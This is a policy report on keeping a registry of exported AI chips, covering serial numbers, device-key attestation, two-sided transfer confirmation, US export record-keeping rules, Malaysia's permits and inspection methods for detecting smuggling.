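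Reading the number by software is much quicker, because one command lists every chip in a server. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can list the chips without the main operating system. According to Nvidia's guide, however, some servers lack one and some controllers cannot read the numbers. In May 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available. The operator installs a small program on each server and gets an inventory of its chips by site. The service is free, according to the trade publication Converge Digest, so a large operator could produce a list for a registry at little expense.

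The operator controls the server that produces the list of serial numbers, so a dishonest operator could edit the list before sending it to a regulator, or send last month's again. Nvidia describes the serial number as immutable, but that applies to the number in the hardware, not to a copy in a text file.

Some chips don't report a serial number. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user who looked through output that others had posted found that consumer GeForce cards always returned "N/A". US export controls have covered certain consumer cards since October 2023, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), and a registry that included those cards would need to use the UUID instead.

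A device key is much harder to fake. The chip signs messages with the key but never reveals it, so an impostor can't get it by reading a label or copying a list. If a repairer moves the processor to another board, the key goes with it, while the printed number stays with the old board. But the chip can sign only when it has power. Avellar and Grunewald point out that checks that rely on signing offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, when resellers have the chips.

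A workable record needs labels that clerks scan while the goods are in boxes, software that reports what is in each server from day to day, and device keys that show whether a reported chip is real.

### How attestation works

Attestation is the exchange in which a chip uses its device key to prove which chip it is. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure for the H100. During manufacture, Nvidia permanently burns a private key into the chip's fuses. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. Anyone with the public key can use it to check signatures made with the private key, but not to work out the private key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and supplies these certificates through a public web service.

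When a registry wants to check a chip, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The registry's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the chip as a challenge. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers of that length, so the same one will practically never come up twice.
2. The chip puts the number into a report, together with digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs the report. It does this with a working key that it derives at each full reset. The device key signs a certificate for the working key.
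3. The software follows the certificates from the working key to the device key and on to Nvidia's own root certificate. It also asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The software checks the signature on the report, confirms that the report contains the number it sent, and compares the firmware fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values.
5. The registry looks up the chip's identifier in its record and finds the serial number, holder and site that should go with it.

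In symbols, the chip computes

signature = Sign(private key, challenge + measurements)

and the registry accepts the reply only if Verify(public key, challenge + measurements, signature) is true and the challenge is its own.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the procedure from outside the company and found five certificates in the chain. Three come from the server's driver software, which an attacker might have altered. The checking software therefore discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a chip holder could supply a fake manufacturer's root certificate and use it to authenticate chips that don't exist.

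Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the chip's model and a unique identifier among the contents of a successful result, but not a printed serial number or a location. For the lookup to work, Nvidia would have to give the registry a table that pairs each identifier with a board number, because only the factory has that information. If a repairer later moves a processor to a new board, someone has to update the table.

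The random challenge prevents a holder from saving one reply, selling the chip and replaying that reply at every later check. The holder can still relay each challenge over the internet to wherever the chip is now and pass the genuine answer back. Attestation therefore shows that the chip exists, works and is reachable, but the registry needs another method, such as measuring the delay of the reply, to judge where the chip is.

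Someone might also steal the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as the main security problem for remote checks, since a thief could then use any computer to answer in the chip's place. CNAS says that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. This is largely true of Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues note that it does not cover advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside, because its designers considered them highly impractical.

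They had in mind somebody who wants to spy on a cloud customer's data. A smuggler, by contrast, owns the chip and can spend months in a laboratory trying to extract its key. But each chip has its own key, so hiding the sale of 1,000 chips would take 1,000 extractions unless a design flaw offered a shortcut, and the method would have to leave the chips working. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how often two chips among millions would look alike.

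Attestation currently faces practical obstacles. On the H100, it is part of setting up confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from the server's operator. The mode requires certain Intel, AMD or Arm processors, and the chip must be reset to turn it on or off. Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence lists Hopper chips, the H100's generation, but attests only the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An operator with a mixed fleet would need separate tools to attest its older chips.

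### What to log

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central database that tracks each chip from the time it leaves manufacture, recording its serial number, ownership history, declared end use and every transfer between organisations or across borders. This is a sound core, but a working record needs more detail. Here is an entry for chip 3005, which a reseller is sending to a data centre inside a server.

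| Field | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and type | 48817, dispatch | lets later entries refer to this one |
| Serial number and device identifier | 3005, 64-bit identifier | ties the board to its processor |
| Parent | server A, position 5 | shows if the chip leaves its server |
| Sender and receiver | reseller, data centre X | names who must confirm |
| Owner | a leasing company | the holder may not own the chip |
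| Site | street address of data centre X | tells an inspector where to go |
| Time of event and time of entry | 10 April, 09:00 and 11:30 | exposes late entries |
| Authorisation | licence number or exemption | shows which conditions apply |
| Declared use | cloud rental | gives later checks something to test |
| Evidence | label scan, carrier's receipt | separates what someone saw from what someone assumed |

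The record needs such an entry whenever a firm makes, ships, receives, installs, removes, repairs, loses or scraps a chip. It also needs one when a chip changes owner or use without moving, because the American rule of November 2026 covers a change of use after export. Granting an export licence should never change the recorded holder, because that would repeat the Defense Department's error with the Stinger missiles.

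Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If a clerk types 3006 instead of 3005, she adds a correction that refers to the original, and both remain visible. Otherwise a dishonest holder could alter the record after a sale, and an investigator would see only the final version.

Registration at manufacture needs particular care, because later checks against the record can't detect the loss of a chip that was never registered. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare registrations with the factory's output logs, shipping documents and large buyers' purchase data. The comparison works best when the records come from different firms. For example, if a packaging company delivered 10,020 working processors and the chip designer registered 10,000, someone would have to account for the other 20.

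### Why sender and receiver both confirm

Reporting a delivery ends the sender's responsibility for the chips, so a sender could benefit from a false report. If the sender's word were enough to record a transfer, a reseller could sell eight chips to a smuggler and name a respectable data centre as the buyer. The data centre would not know that the record listed the chips as being in its building.

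With two-sided confirmation, the sender logs the dispatch, and the receiver does its own scan of the serial numbers and logs the arrival. Until the receiver logs the arrival, the record lists the chips as in transit and the sender remains accountable for them. If the receiver hasn't responded by a deadline, say 14 days after dispatch, the transfer appears on a list of overdue confirmations. The receiver can also dispute the entry if it got seven chips instead of eight, or never ordered any.

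Most overdue confirmations will have innocent causes, such as a parcel waiting in customs or a small reseller with no one to do the paperwork. The list of overdue confirmations is still far shorter than a list of all chips, and each entry includes two firms to call.

Resellers rarely unpack the servers they sell, so requiring them to install every chip and collect a signature from it would be impractical. They can instead scan the server's label and check that the seal on the box is intact, which confirms the server but not its contents. The data centre can then attest each chip when it first switches the server on. If a chip fails attestation, it must have gone missing or stopped working since its last successful attestation, and the record lists everyone who had the server in between.

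Two-sided confirmation fails if both parties lie. Transformer describes shell companies that buy chips and disappear once the goods are on their way to China, and such a company would readily confirm a delivery. Even a truthful confirmation only shows where the chips were on the day it was made. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Every label and device key could have passed a check on the day the chips arrived. With the record, inspectors on a later visit would have had 2,400 serial numbers to look for and the name of the reseller that sold the chips.

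### Chips sold before the record begins

Firms that adopt perpetual inventory start with a full count, which becomes the opening balance. Nobody can count all existing AI chips in one day. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating them through self-reports and physical inspections, then monitoring them.

Self-reports take little effort to collect because honest operators already have the lists, but used alone they produce a false opening balance. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000 chips. Holders declare 900 of them, two firms both claim the same 10, and nobody declares the remaining 90. If the registry opens with only what holders declared, it will omit those 90 chips, which would include any smuggled ones, and no later count can show that they are missing.

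The opening balance should come from the manufacturer's production and sales records, which ought to list every serial number and its first buyer. Most first buyers will have sold the chips on, so the registry would ask each one who bought them, and so on down the chain. Chips that nobody claims should stay in the record as "not located", with no time limit. The label should not imply guilt, because some of these chips will have broken or been scrapped, and some will belong to firms that ignored the registry's request.

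A registry that did this would start with a large shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate, that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, gives a rough idea of its size, though the estimate is very uncertain. Starting with a shortage would be uncomfortable for an agency that wants a smooth launch, but writing off the missing chips would give their holders an amnesty.

The registry could add older chips over time in several ways. The manufacturer could enrol a chip when its holder asks for a warranty repair, and a reseller could do so before a second-hand sale. Operators that use Fleet Intelligence could submit its inventory. Inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites. For chips with a device key, the registry should ask for an attestation at enrolment. Otherwise, a smuggler could declare the serial numbers of chips already in China and give an address in Malaysia.

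The alternative is to record only new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. This is the easiest option and would eventually work. Until then, anyone caught with an unrecorded chip could claim to have bought it before the record began. The manufacturer can limit that excuse by providing the serial numbers and production dates of all its older chips, even if it doesn't know where they are. Nobody could then use the excuse for a chip made after the record began.

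### A ledger for 16 chips

Suppose a manufacturer makes 16 chips with serial numbers 3001 to 3016. A server builder installs them in two servers, A and B, and a reseller sells server A to data centre X and server B to data centre Y. Receivers have 14 days to confirm receipt. The table shows the number of chips recorded for each holder after each event. Data centre Y never confirms receipt, so its balance stays at zero and it has no column.

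| Date | Event | Manufacturer | Builder | Reseller | X | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Manufacturer registers 3001–3016 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 March | Manufacturer ships all 16 to the builder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 9 March | Builder confirms | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 March | Builder installs 3001–3008 in A and 3009–3016 in B, and attests them | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
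| 2 April | Builder ships both servers to the reseller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 April | Reseller scans the server labels and confirms | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 April | Reseller ships A to X and B to Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 14 April | X attests the chips in A and confirms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 April | Y's deadline passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8, overdue |
| 1 June | 3005 has failed; manufacturer registers spare 3017 and ships it to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
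| 4 June | X confirms 3017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 June | X replaces 3005 with 3017 in server A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 June | X ships 3005 to the manufacturer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 17 June | Manufacturer confirms 3005 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The repair on 5 June changes only the parent-child links, not the totals. Chip 3005 no longer has a parent, and server A now contains 3001 to 3004, 3006 to 3008 and 3017. A record that tracked only servers would not show this change.

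If the technician forgets to log the swap, the record still shows 3005 in server A and 3017 on a shelf. The next software reading will list 3017 in the server and no 3005. Data centres replace failed chips routinely, so this pair of mismatches will be common, and someone can resolve it by finding 3005 on the shelf. If 3005 isn't there either, the operator has to account for it.

On 24 April, the eight chips in server B, half of the original chips, are overdue. Y may have the server and not have done the paperwork, or the carrier may have lost it. The reseller may have sold it to somebody else, or Y may have been a shell company that no longer exists. The record doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that the reseller was the last firm to confirm having the server, on 6 April. An investigator can ask the reseller for the carrier's receipt and proof of Y's payment, then visit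 Y's address and look for the eight serial numbers. Because the reseller scanned only the server's label, the investigator should also ask the builder whether all eight chips were inside when it shipped the server.

If the registry had accepted the reseller's word, the table would have shown eight chips moving to Y on 10 April and no sign of a problem. Because the registry requires both sides to confirm a transfer, the final line on 17 June still adds up to 17 chips, but eight of them have been in transit for 68 days. Reviewers therefore have to check how long transfers have been open as well as the total.

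## Who keeps the record and what the law requires

The ledger of 16 chips depended on every firm reporting to the same registry, which no American law requires. Exporters must tell the government what they ship and keep the paperwork, but records of what happens to a chip after its first sale abroad mostly stay with foreign firms.

### What exporters must file and keep

Before a shipment of chips leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details in the Automated Export System, a government database. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read these filings, which the government keeps from the public for commercial and security reasons. When a shipment needs a licence, BIS also has the application, which lists the quantity and the end user. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia never passes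 through an American port, so it would not normally appear in the filings, even if it needs a US licence.

Firms must also keep their own records. *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, covers records including contracts, correspondence, books of account and financial records. As of June 2026, it applied to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export, including freight forwarders. They must keep the records for five years from the export, or from the latest re-export, transfer or diversion they know about. An exporter that shipped a chip in December 2026 and heard nothing more about it could destroy the records in December 2031, when the chip might still be running.

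BIS sees these files only when it asks for them. It can subpoena a firm in the United States that refuses, and go to court if the firm ignores the subpoena. Firms abroad that have to keep records under the regulations must also produce them on request, but Part 762 describes no subpoena procedure for foreign firms.

Part 762 requires a record of the serial number, make, model and calibre of certain exported firearms, but it has no such requirement for chips. A seller doesn't have to write down a chip's serial number, though if it puts the number on an invoice, it has to keep the invoice. Sellers may also throw away warranty certificates, except those for some firearms sold abroad, even though these certificates are among the papers most likely to connect a serial number with a customer. Firms that store their papers as digital images must be able to search them by company, country or document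 number. An official who has seized a chip and knows only its serial number therefore can't count on the exporter being able to find the sale.

Part 762 requires holders of certain Treasury licences for exports to Libya to record when anyone there uses up or destroys the goods, sends them to another country or returns them. BIS could get much of what a chip inventory needs by combining this record of what happens to goods after export with the serial numbers required by the firearms rule.

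### Why shipments do not add up to stock

Suppose export filings show that a data centre received 4,000 chips in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026. Since then it has returned 50 failed chips, scrapped another 50 and legally sold 1,500 to a neighbour. An inspector who expects 6,000 chips finds 4,400, though all the missing chips are legitimately accounted for. Now suppose the operator has also sold 500 chips to a smuggler. The inspector finds 3,900, and the operator says that it sold 2,000 to the neighbour, which nothing in the filings contradicts.

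Filings also omit chips that the exporter has disguised. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises several prosecutions. In one, called Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million to mainland China and Hong Kong. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand, and the paperwork described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". In another case, the defendants allegedly wrote fake contracts with end users in Malaysia and Thailand. A stock figure compiled from these filings would omit the "adapters" and count the other chips as being in Malaysia and Thailand.

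A record that began at the factory would better help detect the chips shipped as "adapters", because their serial numbers would still be listed under the last American buyer that confirmed having them. It would also expose the invented customers, unless the smugglers set up a shell company to confirm the delivery.

BIS can check some legal limits from shipment totals alone, without knowing where any particular chip is. A licence condition published in the Federal Register in January 2026 caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. If a company ships 800,000 chips of one model to those US customers, it may send up to 400,000 to China and Macau combined.

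Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the same licences also require the licensee to document downstream users and restrict resale, which BIS will find hard to audit once the chips are in China. They note that the chips must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States. The laboratory could record every serial number, giving BIS a list of the chips that went to China legally. An investigator who found a chip there could then check whether it was on the list. Without such a list, smugglers can claim that their chips were sold legally.

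Under the November 2026 rule, BIS should learn of some later transfers it has been missing, though only from sellers who comply. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries covers sales within each country as well as shipments to it. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur now generally needs a licence to sell advanced chips to another Malaysian firm. If the buyer qualifies for the exemption for companies with US headquarters, the seller has to report the sale instead.

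### Data centres that report their stock

BIS has asked one group of foreign data centres to report their actual stock of chips. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let approved operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Federal Register, 2024). In return, operators had to report by 15 July and 15 January each year. Each report was to include, "as appropriate", a record of current inventory, the dates chips arrived and who received them, a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of customers.

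These reports gave BIS a starting balance, which it could check because companies that re-exported chips to an approved data centre had to report the quantities twice a year. If suppliers reported sending 5,000 chips and the operator logged 4,800, BIS could ask about the other 200. Few chips should have left legitimately, since an operator could move them within the country only to another of its own approved sites and needed separate permission to re-export them. The operator also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

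The rule did not mention serial numbers, so an operator could report only totals, which would not reveal substitutions. A chip sold on 1 July would first be missing from the report due on 15 January, more than six months later. The operator also wrote the report itself. The programme was not meant for everyone, and BIS expected only about ten applications.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, divided the programme's approved data centres into "universal" and "national" validated end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the guidelines stayed in the code, and CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still showed them in August 2026. The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, and BIS lists Part 748, which contains the programme, among the parts it amends.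 The 2024 terms may therefore no longer apply, so operators should check the current § 748.15 and their own authorisations for their reporting duties.

The programme is a useful precedent, whatever its current status. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS also require other chip holders to keep inventory records.

### Malaysia's permit

Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country, which gives it a record of chips that leave. If Malaysia put serial numbers on the permits and shared them with BIS, the agency could subtract those chips from its count for Malaysia and add them to another country's.

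Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October, customs officers seized 30 servers containing advanced AI chips from a shipment in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport. The shipping papers listed them as electric components. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without a permit. Customs suspected that a syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers.

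The officers found the servers by inspecting the shipment. They could enforce the permit requirement, but permit records alone could not have revealed the servers, because a smuggler who declares a server as a component does not apply for a permit to export chips. Even a perfect inventory of Malaysian data centres would not have shown the servers as missing, because they were only passing through Malaysia.

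A registry would have been most useful after the seizure. If each server held eight chips, the officers could have looked up 240 serial numbers to find the last firm to confirm having each chip. Customs did not disclose where the chips came from and said it was still investigating.

### Proposals for a wider record

In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed that exporters notify BIS when chips change owner or location. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*, the duty would apply to changes involving more than 100 controlled items and a foreign party or place. Exporters would report within a month of beginning the transaction, and BIS would keep the reports in a database.

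The threshold needs revision because it counts items in export category 4A090, which covers both complete computers and circuit boards with advanced chips on them. A hundred items could be 100 cards with one chip each or 100 servers with 800 chips in total. If a server counts as one item, both Malaysian seizures fall below the threshold. A reseller could also split a sale of 300 items into three sales of 100. BIS could prevent most of these problems by counting chips instead of items and adding up each buyer's purchases over a year.

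Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which the agency would use to compare reports from different firms and to select chips at random for checking. They also want it to cover re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every re-exporter and foreign government would cooperate. Grunewald helped write both this proposal and the 2025 one, so they shouldn't count as two independent endorsements.

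In an earlier study, written before the 2024 American election, the research organisation Convergence Analysis considered how such a registry might start. It put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95 per cent and concluded that the government could register new chips by working with two or three companies. It thought later transfers would be much harder to register. American firms already have to report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between them.

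*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes requiring a licence for each transfer. Officials would learn of a sale before it happened and could stop it, but they would also have to process a licence application for every legitimate sale.

The central database that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be international. Chips cross borders several times between the factory and the data centre, so it could track them without relying on one country's jurisdiction. It would need random audits, because a government that helped its companies divert chips could also help them file false entries.

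| Record | Who reports | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| US export filings and licences | exporters and licence applicants | shipments and intended end users |
| Part 762 files | firms, when BIS asks | paperwork for each transaction, usually for five years |
| Validated data centre reports (2024 terms) | approved operators and their re-exporters | current stock, receipts, use and customers |
| Malaysian permits | whoever moves US-origin chips out of or through Malaysia | authorised departures |
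| Notification rule (proposed) | exporters | changes of owner or location for more than 100 items |
| BIS registry (proposed) | exporters and, if they cooperate, re-exporters | serial number and owner of each chip |
| Licence for each transfer (proposed) | whoever wants to transfer chips | transfers that officials have approved |
| International registry (proposed) | firms in all participating countries | each chip's history across borders |

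### One registry or many

Each company could keep its own chip records in a standard format and answer questions from BIS, as American drug companies do for the FDA. Alternatively, a government could run one central registry, or several governments and manufacturers could run a shared registry, with each member seeing only part of it.

Separate company records would be the least complete because nobody would routinely compare them. An investigator tracing a seized chip would have to go from firm to firm, and might reach one that had closed or would not answer. If two data centres claimed the same chip, neither would know about the other's claim. A central registry could flag the duplicate when the second firm entered it. A shared registry could do the same if all its members used a common index of serial numbers.

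Commercial secrecy is the best argument for leaving the records with companies, because a full registry would reveal who buys from whom and how much computing power each AI company owns. But detecting a missing chip doesn't require prices or contract terms, so the registry could store only each chip's identifiers, holder, site, dates and status. Companies would keep the rest in their own files until an investigator had a reason to request it. The customer list would still be sensitive, though the government already holds part of it in confidential export filings.

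A central registry would also be a target for thieves, who could use it to find warehouses full of chips, and for foreign spies, who could use it to map American allies' computing power. Someone who could alter entries might do more damage by marking 1,000 diverted chips as scrapped. To reveal such changes, the registry could compute a hash of all its entries each day and send it to manufacturers and partner governments. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. If someone rewrote an old entry, a freshly computed hash would no longer match the copies held elsewhere. This check would not catch an entry that was false when the holder made it.

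Storing the data would cost little compared with paying staff to resolve errors. Suppose a million chips change hands once a year, and 1 per cent of the transfers each take an official an hour to resolve. That is 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time jobs. At 12 per cent, the share of checks that were overdue in Ukraine in May 2024, the work would take nearly 70 people. Many chips travel together, so one phone call might settle hundreds of entries, but getting an answer from a reseller abroad can take days. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave the agency short of resources. They also describe its technology as outdated.

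Foreign governments would be more willing to join a registry they helped run, but negotiating one could take years. BIS could start sooner with a small central registry, in which manufacturers record chips as they make and sell them, and connect it to other countries' records as those countries agree. This would at least prevent new chips from leaving the factory unrecorded during the negotiations.

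### Objections from industry and host governments

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, and its stated concerns included harm to American innovation. The rule would have required licences worldwide, so the protests are only indirect evidence of how companies would react to a registry. Convergence Analysis argues that a registry would not by itself slow innovation because it would not forbid any sale. That is true as long as deliveries can go ahead while a mismatch is unresolved. Otherwise BIS would face the FDA's problem of faulty records holding up legitimate goods. Letting deliveries proceed would also let some smuggled chips through, but investigators would at least have their serial numbers.

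Cost is a weaker objection for Nvidia than for its resellers. Grunewald and Fist conceded that the extra customer checks they proposed would be expensive, but thought chip companies could afford them after years of rapid growth. Small resellers have not had that growth. Nvidia could spare them from buying software by providing a free website where they scan a label and confirm a delivery.

Companies may also fear how a government would later use the registry, and they have some reason to. One benefit of registration, according to Convergence Analysis, is that it would lay the groundwork for further rules, such as limits on the computing power available to certain organisations. Congress could reassure companies somewhat by restricting the data to export enforcement, but a later Congress could lift the restriction.

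Host governments' objection is that a foreign power would be keeping a list of what is in their data centres. The United States could compel reporting through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Firms that refused to report could lose access to new chips. Convergence Analysis expects this to provoke substantial resistance from allies worried about American overreach and surveillance. Tang and Tran add that tighter conditions heighten a country's counterintelligence concerns and give it a reason to rely on its own computing power. Their main example is China, but a Gulf or Southeast Asian government could reason the same way.

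Each host government could keep the record for its own territory. It would tell BIS, by serial number, which chips are present, which have left and which are missing, but not what the chips are used for. In return, BIS would send it the serial numbers of chips exported there, which its customs officers could use at the airport. But BIS would have to trust the host's figures or negotiate the right to check them.

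Washington has so far relied more on pressure. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. Malaysia's experience may make other host countries doubt that they would gain from helping. Malaysia introduced its permit under American pressure and announced the seizure of the 30 servers on 28 October. Three weeks later, the United States still imposed a licence requirement on chips going to Malaysia. BIS could encourage cooperation by relaxing that requirement for chips if the host government records their serial numbers, holders and departures and lets inspectors check this information.

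## Checking that recorded chips are where they should be

Warehouse staff can count stock by walking along the shelves, but exported chips may be in crates, on aircraft or in locked buildings that belong to foreign companies. A government has six practical ways to check on them: it can match shipping papers, hide trackers in shipments, inspect sites, watch live video, ask holders to send chips in, or measure how far a chip is from a known server.

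Avellar and Grunewald rated all of these except trackers in September 2026, treating live video as two methods.

| Check | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers | low | relatively established | not invasive |
| Site inspection | high | established | invasive |
| Live video from fixed cameras | medium | relatively established | relatively invasive, for setup only |
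| Live video walkthrough | medium | relatively established | relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | high | novel | relatively invasive |
| Location measured from the chip | high | novel | not invasive |

A high rating means the check would be hard to evade for well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who supply forbidden customers. A medium rating means a sophisticated opponent could get around the check, and a low rating means a single opponent with moderate resources could defeat it. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not the results of tests. They are also a poor guide to coverage, since location measurement is rated high even though it can't locate a chip in a box.

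### Matching shipping papers

An auditor can check the papers before anyone switches a chip on. She picks shipments at random and collects the documents that different firms produced for each one. These include the export licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (which describes what the carrier took on board) and the destination warehouse's receiving log. She then checks that they agree on the parties, quantities and destination.

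Suppose the licence and invoice cover 800 chips in 100 servers and the waybill lists 100 servers, but the receiving log shows only 96. The auditor has to find four servers containing 32 chips, and she knows the discrepancy arose between the carrier's pick-up and receipt at the warehouse.

This is desk work that needs no access to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of it if BIS built an online platform where firms could upload their documents. BIS already has the legal authority to review such documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

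A match shows only that the documents agree with one another. A shell company can forge a receiving log as easily as an invoice, though it would have more trouble faking the carrier's tracking data, since the carrier has no stake in the sale. Chips are also harder to trace after a resale. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew it meant to divert them, and ignoring warning signs doesn't excuse them. A foreign reseller is liable under US law, but American auditors would usually need its government's help to inspect its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see paper checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

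### Trackers hidden in shipments

Officials can also track shipments directly. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, reports that US authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted. Investigators have used the technique for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. People in the server trade said the trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

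BIS typically takes part in these operations, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations. Nobody has published what the operations cost. The device presumably costs little compared with the work of choosing a shipment, reaching it unseen and following the signal. The buyer doesn't have to cooperate but must not know about the tracking.

A tracker shows where a box is in transit or in a warehouse, when the chips inside have no power and cannot report anything. If the box goes to Shenzhen instead of Kuala Lumpur, prosecutors have good evidence against whoever sent it there. But a tracker shows only its own location, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a Malaysian warehouse and ship the servers on. One source told Reuters of seeing pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

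Trackers suit investigations better than routine stock control. Officials use them only in shipments under suspicion, and Reuters could not establish how often. If every crate had a hidden tracker, smugglers would soon learn where to look.

### Site inspection

Inspectors can check chips in person once they are in a data centre. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the holder first sends them the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet them. On site, inspectors confirm the staff's identities and pick a random sample of chips. They compare the chips' serial numbers with the list and with the site's own equipment database. They also look for signs that labels have been moved and confirm that the machines work, because defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly passed off dummies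 as real servers. Finally, they take photographs stamped with the time and place, then file a report.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then using attestation to confirm the result. An inspector in the room can carry out attestation better than a distant registry can. If she disconnects a server from the outside network before sending the challenge, the holder can't easily relay it to a chip in another country. She can save the signed reply and verify it later.

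Serial numbers also make it harder to hide missing chips before an inspection. A data centre that has sold 500 of its 5,000 chips could borrow 500 from a neighbour for the day and pass a simple count, but the borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers. The holder would have to get its own chips back or make convincing fakes, and both take time, so inspectors should give as little notice as possible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post by Laiba Rehman, makes the same argument about notice and cites nuclear inspections as the model.

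An inspection proves that certain chips were in a certain room on a certain day. It can be useful even without a good record. If shipments suggest that a company holds 20,000 chips but its building has room for only 2,000, inspectors can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

Inspection requires more access than any other method, because outsiders walk through a building full of customers' machines. It also takes a lot of labour and travel. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found an anomaly.

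### Live video

Video saves the inspector the journey. It can come from cameras that stay in the building or from one that the staff carry around.

Fixed cameras let the auditor check on the chips at any time. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that a second camera would film anyone who tampered with the first. Each camera would also hold a cryptographic certificate to show which device the pictures came from. UN inspectors once used remotely controlled cameras in a similar way at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The IAEA's sealed cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates, but could not confirm that it stamps its pictures with a time and place.

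In a video walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor gives directions by call. She might ask to see the outside of the building, then rack 14, then the serial numbers of five chips she has just picked from the list. To check that the video is live, she can read out a code and have the staff member hold it up to the camera. Walkthroughs suit buildings where nobody can install permanent cameras.

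The main risk is that an operator replaces the live feed with a synthetic one, which software can now do, so the auditor's requests have to be unpredictable. Avellar and Grunewald also mention a nuclear safeguards system that surrounds guarded items with a curtain of laser scanners. An operator would have to defeat the scanners and the cameras at the same time.

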